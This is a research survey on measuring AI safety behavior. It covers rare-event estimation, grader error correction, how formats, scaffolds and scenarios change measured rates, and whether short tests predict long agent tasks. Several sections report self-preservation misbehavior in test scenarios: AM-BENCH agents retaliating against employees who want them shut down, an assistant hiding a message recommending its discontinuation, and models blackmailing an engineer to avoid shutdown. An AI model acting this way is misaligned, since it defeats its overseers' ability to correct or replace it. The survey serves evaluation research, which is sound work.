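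In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior from a model's replies alone. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, generate variations on them, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts each round, three rounds reach behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, would produce extremely long output. Their prompts are strings of word fragments picked by a mathematical procedure, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users will see the behavior.

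For still rarer events, the best method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models where they could check the estimates. Methods that searched for triggering prompts often found none and estimated zero. Another method tended to overestimate, so it did worse than the researchers' own method when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but better when they penalized underestimates heavily.

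### Predicting many attempts at one prompt

Someone who wants a harmful answer can send the same prompt repeatedly. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A prompt with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast such results by assuming that success probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. They also sampled more from the prompts that had succeeded least. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per prompt.

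Much of that success depends on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if testers run each prompt n times, the counts of successes generally can't determine what would happen in more than n attempts, however many prompts they use. Suppose one prompt works on average once in 1,000 tries and another once in 100,000. In 16 attempts, both will almost always fail every time. In 1,000 attempts, the first has a 63% chance of working at least once, and the second has a 1% chance.

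Singh and Singh then used public records of 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred math and programming problems. They calculated how precisely one could estimate the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts from only 16 attempts per problem. The highest possible answer was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for the two sets of results where it had been widest. Repeated attempts at the same problem can therefore be essential for predicting what a persistent user will achieve, even when they add almost nothing to an estimate of the average rate.

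### Grading errors and rare behavior

All these estimates assume that someone can tell which outputs show the behavior. When the behavior is rare, a grader's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean transcripts:

| | Real cases | Clean transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
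| Flagged | 90 | about 500 | about 590 |

The reported rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are false. If the developer eliminated 90% of the behavior, the reported rate would fall only to 0.51%.

False alarms also build up when testers sample one prompt many times. If a grader wrongly flagged one clean output in 50,000, about 18% of harmless prompts would receive at least one flag in 10,000 outputs. Angell and colleagues report about the same figure for Olmo-3-7B, so grading errors could account for much of that result. Grading errors can't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the grader makes many more mistakes on that model's replies.

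Solving the earlier formula for grading errors for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978. In the example, it subtracts 0.5% from 0.59% and divides by 0.895, which gives the true rate of 0.1%. But because the two subtracted numbers are so close, a small error in the specificity has a large effect. If the grader really flags 0.6% of clean transcripts and the testers believe it flags 0.5%, their corrected rate will be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it really flags 0.4%, the corrected rate will be slightly negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the result is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate.

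*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate θ:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here r is the reported rate among n transcripts, s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean transcripts and real cases that people have labeled to measure the grader's errors. When θ is small, the middle term dominates, so most of the transcripts testers label should be clean ones. Even with 100,000 graded transcripts and 500 labels of each kind, the standard error in the example is 0.35 percentage points, more than three times the true rate. Reducing it to about half the true rate would take roughly 35,000 labeled clean transcripts.

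Actual label sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. On a labeled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough to estimate how often reviewers agree, but not to measure a behavior that occurs once in a thousand conversations. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate throughout the full set.

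A weak grader amplifies errors in the corrected rate, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin toss. On the biology questions where Fiedler found that a correction reversed the comparison between two models, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting both models with error rates measured on only one could leave the comparison further from the truth than no correction.

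Graders can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about 20% of the known types of failure in a system that handled transactions, and reported none in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero can't limit the true rate without separate human data. Researchers who have measured a grader's sensitivity on similar cases can still use the rule of three if they divide its limit by that sensitivity. For 300 transcripts with no flags and a sensitivity of 20%, the highest plausible rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

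When false alarms are the main problem, people can check every flagged transcript. In the earlier example, this means reading 590 transcripts instead of 100,000, and it removes the false alarms while keeping the 90 real cases the grader caught. The ten cases it missed are harder to find because they are scattered among more than 99,000 unflagged transcripts. Someone reading those at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one. Testers can instead plant known examples and count how many the grader catches, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely those examples resemble the failures that occur in use.

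## How format, tools and scenario change measured behavior

The estimates in the last section assume that test prompts come from the same source as deployment prompts, which is usually false. Testers often ask multiple-choice questions, leave out the tools and software a product will include, and write scenarios that few users will encounter. The *generalization gap* is the difference between a system's behavior in the tested contexts and in the contexts that matter.

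### An error that more transcripts do not reduce

If testers draw n independent transcripts from their test contexts, the error in their estimate of the deployment rate has two parts:

expected squared error = (variance of one transcript) / n + (generalization gap)²

Only sampling error shrinks as n grows. The chatbot flattered in 4.8% of the testers' chats and 16% of chats in deployment, a gap of 11.2 percentage points, which is about nine times the standard error of a 300-transcript sample. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so a larger sample of the testers' chats would narrow the interval around a rate near 4.8% without correcting for the higher rate in deployment.

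Those testers could have closed the gap by reweighting their counts, but only because their sample included some grief chats. The same problem arises when the test leaves out the format, software or situation in which people will use the model.

### The same questions in two formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in two forms. One form listed the possible answers, and the other asked the model to answer in its own words. The table shows the share of good answers on the four larger sets of questions:

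| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Switching from multiple-choice to open answers raised the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and lowered the knowledge score by 9. The switch also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Claude Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions (57% against 42%) but less often on open ones (60% against 75%).

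A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Gringras therefore treats these figures as differences between two whole test procedures, which may not reflect any change in the models' underlying safety. In a side experiment, a scoring fault raised the measured difference between two agent frameworks from 15 points to 48. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer.

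### The same model inside different software

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that splits up tasks, supplies tools and passes messages. In the main experiment, Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 answers. Three of the benchmarks covered sycophancy, bias and misconceptions, and the fourth tested whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

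- **ReAct:** the model can work in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a notepad.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. The scaffolds changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

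| Scaffold | Bias | Misconceptions | Sycophancy | Refusals | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| Critic | −7.6 | +4.1 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | −8.3 | −19.3 | +0.2 | +6.7 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat average changes of less than 2 points as negligible, and the changes from ReAct and the critic were both that small. But the critic's average combined a large loss on bias questions with gains elsewhere. The loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

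A further experiment suggests that the critic's instructions matter more than its presence. With mild instructions, accuracy on bias questions changed by less than 4 points. A strict instruction to look for bias, with the same number of calls to the model, lowered accuracy by 2 to 22 points, depending on the model. The models more often answered that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer.

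Map-reduce did worst partly because it changed the format. When a model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts usually left out the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the lost points in four models and none in a fifth model. The 7.3-point drop applies to running these tests through map-reduce, but it is weak evidence that the scaffold makes models less safe in other work.

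The averages also hide models that moved in opposite directions. These are the rates at which five models resisted sycophancy:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

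Someone who had seen only the first three results for Opus would have predicted about 49% for map-reduce and been wrong by 17 points. For Llama, they would have predicted about 12%, but the result was 30%. Results from several contexts can agree closely and still be a poor guide to behavior in a context that differs from all of them in some important way.

### A reliability somewhere between 0 and 0.88

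Many developers want to summarize a model's safety in one number. Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate how well an average over four benchmarks and four scaffolds would rank models, treating the benchmarks and scaffolds as random draws from larger sets. For the five models with complete data, the coefficient was 0.251. This is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' averages on these tests and their averages on another draw of four benchmarks and four scaffolds.

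The variance estimates behind this figure imply that the models' general levels have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The choice of benchmarks and scaffolds shifts a model's average, relative to the others, by about 4.5 points. Much of this shift occurs because different models do well on different benchmarks. Gringras calculates that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

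All of this is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.879. The interval comes from resampling five models with replacement, and a typical resample contains only three or four different models. The estimate also rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. The interval is too wide to establish either that an average safety score is useless or that it ranks models well. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on such a score, which is reasonable as a precaution.

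The low estimate is compatible with Petrova and Burden's finding that one factor accounted for 60% of the differences between 24 models on 37 behaviors. Their behaviors correlated with one another at 0.54 on average. If four benchmarks did the same, the Spearman-Brown formula would give their average score a reliability of 0.82, which is inside the interval. The true reliability could still be lower for Gringras's benchmarks, because they differ in format and scoring, while Petrova and Burden used a single grader and a similar kind of conversation throughout.

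### Office work with and without a temptation

The situation can matter even more than the format or the software. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models simulated office jobs in 35 scenarios, one for each combination of seven industries and five kinds of threat to the agent, such as being shut down or losing access to data. While doing routine tasks, the agent could discover the threat and an improper way to respond to it. In one scenario, an agent working in insurance reviews the expense claims of an employee who wants it shut down, and could flag them as suspicious.

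The researchers ran each model 25 times per scenario, then repeated the experiment without the threat, the opportunity or both. Five of the models misbehaved at these rates:

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
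| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With neither a threat nor an opportunity, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 look equally safe and DeepSeek-R1 looks worse. With both a threat and an opportunity, Gemini misbehaves 62.1% of the time, about five times as often as GPT-5.4 and almost twice as often as DeepSeek. A million more transcripts of routine work would make the estimate of Gemini's 0.3% rate in the first condition more precise, but wouldn't help predict its rate in the second.

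Models also differed in which scenarios affected them. GPT-5.4 mini hardly ever misbehaved in the media scenarios but reliably did in a healthcare scenario where the agent was losing access to patient information. Zhang and colleagues report that no two models had the same pattern. Since each combination of industry and threat has only one scenario, the results can't separate the effect of either from the details of the particular story. With 25 runs, a scenario that produced no misbehavior could still have a true rate of up to about 11%.

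### Twelve changes to a scenario

A more systematic approach is to vary many details independently and estimate the effect of each. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, did this with 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. Each environment gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. For example, an assistant screening a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

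The researchers set 12 features of each environment at random and fitted a *logistic model* to the results:

probability of misbehavior = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's current setting. Each feature multiplies the *odds* of the behavior (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a fixed amount. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to 50%, and 96% to 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 percentage points.

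The formula assumes that a feature has the same effect on the odds whatever the other features are, which may be too simple. In AM-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 0.7% of runs with neither threat nor opportunity, 14.1% with only the threat and 35.1% with only the opportunity. Multiplying the two effects on the odds predicts 93% with both, but the actual rate was 54.6%. Some of this shortfall could come from averaging over 35 different scenarios, so the result is a reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't disprove it.

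Six of the 12 features were *strategic*, meaning they affected whether misbehavior would serve the model's goals. They included a conflict between the model's goal and people's wishes, a threat to the model, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently.

To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much the strategic features improved the statistical model's fit when added before the other features and when added after them, then averaged the two results. Strategic features contributed slightly more than half of the total improvement, and their share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. These shares are fractions of the improvement from all 12 features together, not of the misbehavior itself, and a different choice of features would have given a different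 split.

A conflict over goals usually increased misbehavior, but whether the misbehavior would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences, although this detail was subtler in the scenarios than the threats and conflicts were. Adding irrelevant text increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. Shortening a scenario to save money could therefore change how companies' models compare.

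The label "misbehavior" can also be misleading. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in an environment where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as misbehavior, though it may have been well meant.

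### How searching for misbehavior biases the result

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of these environments, so they changed the environments until they saw some. Many studies of misaligned AI do the same. This is a legitimate way to show that a failure is possible, but it can bias conclusions about what causes the failure, a problem the researchers call *circular analysis*.

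Suppose testers write 20 versions of a scenario in which a company threatens to replace a model, and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version, with or without the threat. If the testers run each version 20 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version will show misbehavior three or more times, a measured rate of at least 15%. If they then remove the threat from that version and run it 20 more times, they will probably see about one case. The threat seems to have tripled the rate, but the rate fell because the first result was partly luck, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

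Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would expose that mistake. The rerun would not help if the search had found an unusual combination of details that really does produce misbehavior. Changing almost any detail would then make misbehavior less frequent, so a drop after removing the threat would not show that the model cares about its own survival. Testers would also have to remove other, similarly prominent details and compare the drops.

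To reduce the bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, which they believe protects their comparisons between features. But they still selected environments that produced misbehavior, and they caution that the results may not carry over to more natural settings. The same caution applies to AM-Bench. Its scenarios are built around temptation, so a 62% rate in them does not predict the rate in office work.

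### Why changes can be more informative than rates

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should study how behavior changes with circumstances as well as how often it occurs. They imagine a new model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than earlier models. It may care less about its survival, or it may have become more reluctant to interfere with any process people have set up. Both explanations fit the lower rate, but they predict different behavior under a threat that looks nothing like a shutdown. Testers could learn more by varying whether interference would save the model. A model that cares about its survival should interfere more often when interference would work.

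This is a good argument for finding out why a model misbehaves, since predicting its behavior in a new situation requires knowing the reason. Rates are still necessary, though. A circumstance that doubles the odds of misbehavior adds about 10 cases per million conversations if the original rate is 1 in 100,000, and about 10,000 if it is 1 in 100. Effects estimated in artificial scenarios could help estimate p(x) for untested contexts, but only with a baseline rate from real use and some evidence that the effects are the same there.

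### Tests that resemble the training data

Developers can also create a generalization gap by training a model on cases like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which AI models face fictional dilemmas and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar cases improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits of their behavior.

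According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%. The researchers also trained models on conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (fragments of text) of these conversations improved the score as much as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

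A low score is better evidence of a model's broader dispositions after the advice training than after training on scenarios like the test's. Before any training, the test's scenarios are a sample from a wider class of dilemmas. Once a developer trains on similar scenarios, they no longer represent the rest of that class, because the developer has specifically corrected the model's behavior in them. Advice to a user is different enough from the test that an improvement after the advice training suggests a broader change. Outside testers seldom know what a model was trained on, so they often can't tell whether an improvement is broad or limited to scenarios like the test's.

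A shorter post by Anthropic, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. AM-Bench provides a partial outside check. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the later models, misbehaved in only 0.2% of runs across the benchmark's 35 scenarios. The improvement therefore extends beyond the original test, at least to other stories about an agent under threat.

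### Testing the model and testing the product

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that tests of a model alone can never establish how it will behave in deployment. They write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold, including its prompts and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and any human oversight. In their example, two hospitals use the same model. One passes doctors' questions straight to it, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently although M is identical, so no fact about M alone can determine B.

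They also found that none of the 16 benchmarks they examined scored whether a system helps users check its answers. They then ran three models with four sets of instructions and had people rate 180 transcripts for this quality from 0 to 2. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 under all four sets.

The hospital example is sound, but it shows only that M doesn't fully determine B. A test can still be useful evidence, and how useful depends on how much S and C change the behavior. In this experiment, S and C had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, so a test with any one set of instructions would have predicted its behavior with the others, although there were only about 15 transcripts for each set. Opus would have needed a separate test for each set. Gringras's results are similarly mixed. Two scaffolds had small average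 effects, while the third had large effects in opposite directions on some models.

The argument would also rule out more than intended. Users and tasks change, so C next month will differ from C today, and even deployment data can't strictly determine future behavior. Nobody can test M entirely alone either, since asking a plain question with no tools still involves choosing an S and a C. In practice, a test is more informative the more closely its combination of M, S and C resembles the one people will use.

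Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only tests of models allow fair comparisons between companies. They reply that testers could agree on a fixed set of scaffolds and run every model in each. They also consider the objection that companies already monitor their products, and respond that figures such as clicks and user retention show whether a product meets the company's goals but may not show whether it serves its users. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this second reply, since the flattering update had done well in a trial with real users.

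Their main recommendation is to state which scaffold and setting each result comes from. A company that builds a single product can also test the model inside that product, with its actual tools and instructions. A company that sells access to a model can't do this, because its customers will write thousands of scaffolds that it never sees. It can instead test a varied sample of scaffolds, report the results separately, and check how well results from some scaffolds predict results from the others.

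## What short tests show about long tasks

A test can match the format, tools and scenario of real work and still be much shorter. Testers often judge an agent from one reply or a few steps, while its real tasks may take hundreds. A long task can go differently from a short one for three reasons. *Compounding* means that a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong, even if each step is no riskier. *Accumulation* means that earlier errors, tool outputs and conversation affect later steps. *Adaptation* means that a user or environment responds to what the system has done, as when a customer who gets a vague answer asks a sharper question.

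Some studies of long tasks measure competence, such as whether an agent can finish a programming project, while others measure disposition, such as whether it carries out a harmful request. An agent may lose track of a long project and still never misuse its access to files, so evidence about competence is weak evidence about disposition, and vice versa.

### More steps, more chances to fail

If each step of a task fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to repeated attempts at one prompt. A 0.1% chance of failure per step gives about a 39% chance of at least one failure in 500 steps.

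| Chance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Clean short tests guarantee little about long tasks, even if the agent behaves the same way throughout. By the rule of three, 300 clean single-step tests are compatible with a failure rate of 1% per step, and at that rate a 500-step task would almost certainly include a failure. To show that such a task goes wrong less than 5% of the time, testers would need about 30,000 clean steps. About 60 clean runs of the whole task would support the same limit. Those runs also add up to 30,000 steps, so they save no work, but they don't rely on the assumption that the agent is as reliable at step 400 as at step 1.

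The way the risk of failure compounds over many steps matters most for behavior such as deleting records, where one failure can do most of the damage. For flattery, the average rate per reply matters more, and compounding doesn't change that rate. In tests of competence, an agent can often notice and fix a mistake, so one failed step doesn't always cause the task to fail.

The calculation also overstates the danger if failures cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the 0.1% average comes from a 1% chance of failure per step in one task out of ten and no chance in the other nine. Then only about 10% of 500-step tasks will include a failure, instead of 39%. Testers who know only the average can't tell which situation they have.

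### Subtracting what short tests predict

Because of compounding, a low success rate on long tasks doesn't show that length itself makes an agent worse. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate the two. Their proposal concerns competence, mainly in programming, and works as follows:

1. Divide the long task into stages that a test can check, such as finding a bug or updating a database.
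2. Start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages correctly completed, and measure how often it succeeds.
3. Multiply these success rates to get the expected success rate for the whole task.
4. Let the same agent, with the same instructions and tools, do the whole task from start to finish, and measure how often it succeeds.
5. Divide the expected rate by the observed rate and take the natural logarithm. The result is the *horizon residual*.

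In one example, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, so its expected success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent actually succeeds 10% of the time, about a quarter as often as the short tests predict, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. The residual would be zero if the prediction were correct and negative if the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes or learned from feedback.

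Estimating the residual takes many full runs. With 100 runs of each stage and 100 of the whole task, the true ratio in this example could be anywhere from about 2 to 8, based on Peng and colleagues' formula for the residual's variance. Most of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only about ten of them succeed.

Evaluators can also split the residual by stage to see where the agent does worse than predicted. The cause is sometimes in an earlier stage, since a mistake in the first repair may not lead to a failure until the third.

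The answer also depends on how testers set up the stages. If they tell the agent which file to repair, they give it information it would have to find for itself in the full task. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable set-ups could give residuals with opposite signs. They recommend choosing several set-ups in advance and drawing a conclusion only if they all give the same sign. None of the studies they reviewed had carried out the whole procedure, so its usefulness is still untested.

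The same subtraction would work for dispositions if "success" meant getting through a stage without misbehaving. The expected rate of runs without misbehavior would then be the product of the rates for each stage.

### When earlier steps change later ones

Some of the experiments that Peng and colleagues review isolate the effect of accumulation. In ChainSWE, agents fixed a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had solved from the correct version. Chance could explain some of these 318 failures, since an agent may solve a bug on one run and miss it on the next.

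Another experiment on competence varied the number of errors in the history while keeping its length and format fixed. Models were more accurate when the history contained fewer errors, so its content mattered as well as its length. In a similar experiment on disposition, models played repeated games in which they could cooperate or act selfishly. They cooperated much more when researchers replaced the history with an equally long record of cooperation. Gradual drift in a model's persona or an agent's goal is another form of accumulation.

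A test that starts from an empty history can't detect any of these effects. Testers can detect some of them without running whole tasks by starting from a *prefix*, the part of a conversation or work session that comes before the measured reply. Williams and colleagues did this with real conversations.

### Where one reply predicted many

Short tests predict some dispositions well. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare how often eight open models refused in a single reply and how often they ended a full, multi-turn run by refusing. The two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often in the full runs and four less often.

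The models also ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The single replies predicted well which requests a model would refuse in the full runs, with a correlation of 0.82 across requests.

Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, refusing 7.5% of requests in single replies and 31.6% in full runs. Without it, the average difference would be 3.8 points. It was also the least competent of the eight models, meeting every requirement of the task in only 6% of the runs where it used the harmful tool, so some of its late refusals may have come from trouble using the tools.

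Rodríguez and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive, because the prompts and available tools differed as well as the number of turns. In their main experiment, tools had a much larger effect. When they moved harmful requests from ordinary conversation to a setting where the model had tools and instructions to use them, refusals fell by 16 to 84 points, depending on the model. A tester who can make only one improvement to a chat-based refusal test should probably add tools rather than more turns.

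Single replies may work well here because an AgentHarm task states the harmful request at the start, so a model can refuse immediately. Single replies should predict less when the danger becomes clear only later in a conversation. For *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 four-turn conversations of this kind, in which a safe answer depends on earlier turns, and 715 single messages. An automatic grader scored 13 open models on both sets for how safely and helpfully they answered.

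The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.73, but several models changed places:

| Model | Rank on single messages | Rank on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 6 | 1 |

The model with the best score on single messages was also good in conversations, though not the best. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Measurement noise lowers the observed correlation, since each model's conversation score is based on just 100 conversations.

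The two sets contain different items, so the changes in rank may be partly due to subject matter. The user also sends the same four messages whatever the model replies, so the conversations can show effects that build up over several turns, but not effects that depend on the user responding to what the model says.

### Where longer tests found more unsafe behavior

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested agents in simulated workplaces, with a simulated user who responded to the agent's actions. Most runs had a limit of four turns, but they also ran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% with the four-turn limit to 49.4% with the ten-turn limit.

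The increase was largest in 35 scenarios designed to test whether agents become unreliable over many steps, where extra turns raised the rate from 62.9% to 80.0%. In another 35, designed to test whether agents drift from their original objective, the rate was 62.9% with either turn limit.

The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but it combines changes in both directions. If Jia and colleagues used the standard exact test for paired results, that p-value implies 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and six changed from unsafe to safe. Extra turns can't undo an unsafe act, so those six changes probably reflect chance differences between runs or in the grading.

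The increase is also much smaller than it would be if the risk compounded over turns. If the risk per turn were constant and every run used all its turns, a rate of 43.3% after four turns would become 76% after ten. One likely reason is that runs ended as soon as the agent gave a final answer, so many may never have used the extra turns. Another is that the risk varies by scenario, with some likely to go wrong early and others unlikely to go wrong at all.

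Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, found a larger effect. They tested 13 models as agents in runs that averaged 14.7 turns, then repeated the tests with shorter limits. They also repeated them with a simulated user who could not see the agent's previous reply and so could not adapt to it. These are the rates of unsafe behavior for six of the models:

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Full length, user does not adapt |
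|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 37% |

Averaged over all 13 models, the rate rose from 6% in one turn to 22% at full length. Without adaptation, the full-length rate was 12%. Some of the gap between 12% and 22% may arise because a user who can't see the replies sends messages that no longer fit the conversation.

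The one-turn tests badly underestimated the rates, but they ranked all 13 models in the same order as the full-length tests, apart from a few ties among the safest models. The tests with a user who did not adapt also gave the same order, apart from ties. A short test could therefore have identified the safer of two models in this benchmark while missing most of the risk from either.

The repeated risk of failure at each turn could more than explain why longer runs are unsafe more often. If GPT-4o's 5% risk in one turn applied independently to each of 14.7 turns, about 53% of its runs would be unsafe, but the measured rate was 22%. Repeated runs suggest that its failures cluster in certain scenarios. GPT-4o failed in 23% of test set-ups when Asif and colleagues ran each once, and failed at least once in 42% when they ran each five times. If every set-up had carried the same risk, it would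 have failed at least once in 73% of them over five runs.

In 16 unsafe runs, none of the failures occurred in the first four turns, and half had occurred by turn 11. This is hard to reconcile with the tests limited to four turns, which found more than half as many failures as the full-length tests. Either those 16 runs were unusual, or the simulated users made the decisive request sooner when they had fewer turns. If the users did this, a test designed to last four turns would reveal much more than the first four turns of a long one.

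Making tests longer doesn't ensure that they agree. The benchmark by Jia and colleagues and BLINDSPOT have two models in common, and they rank them in opposite order for safety. In the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was unsafe in more than 80% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in fewer than 10%. In BLINDSPOT, the rates were 7% and 41%, respectively. Both benchmarks give agents tools, several turns and a user who adapts. They differ in their scenarios, instructions and definitions of unsafe behavior, and for these two models those differences mattered far more than length.

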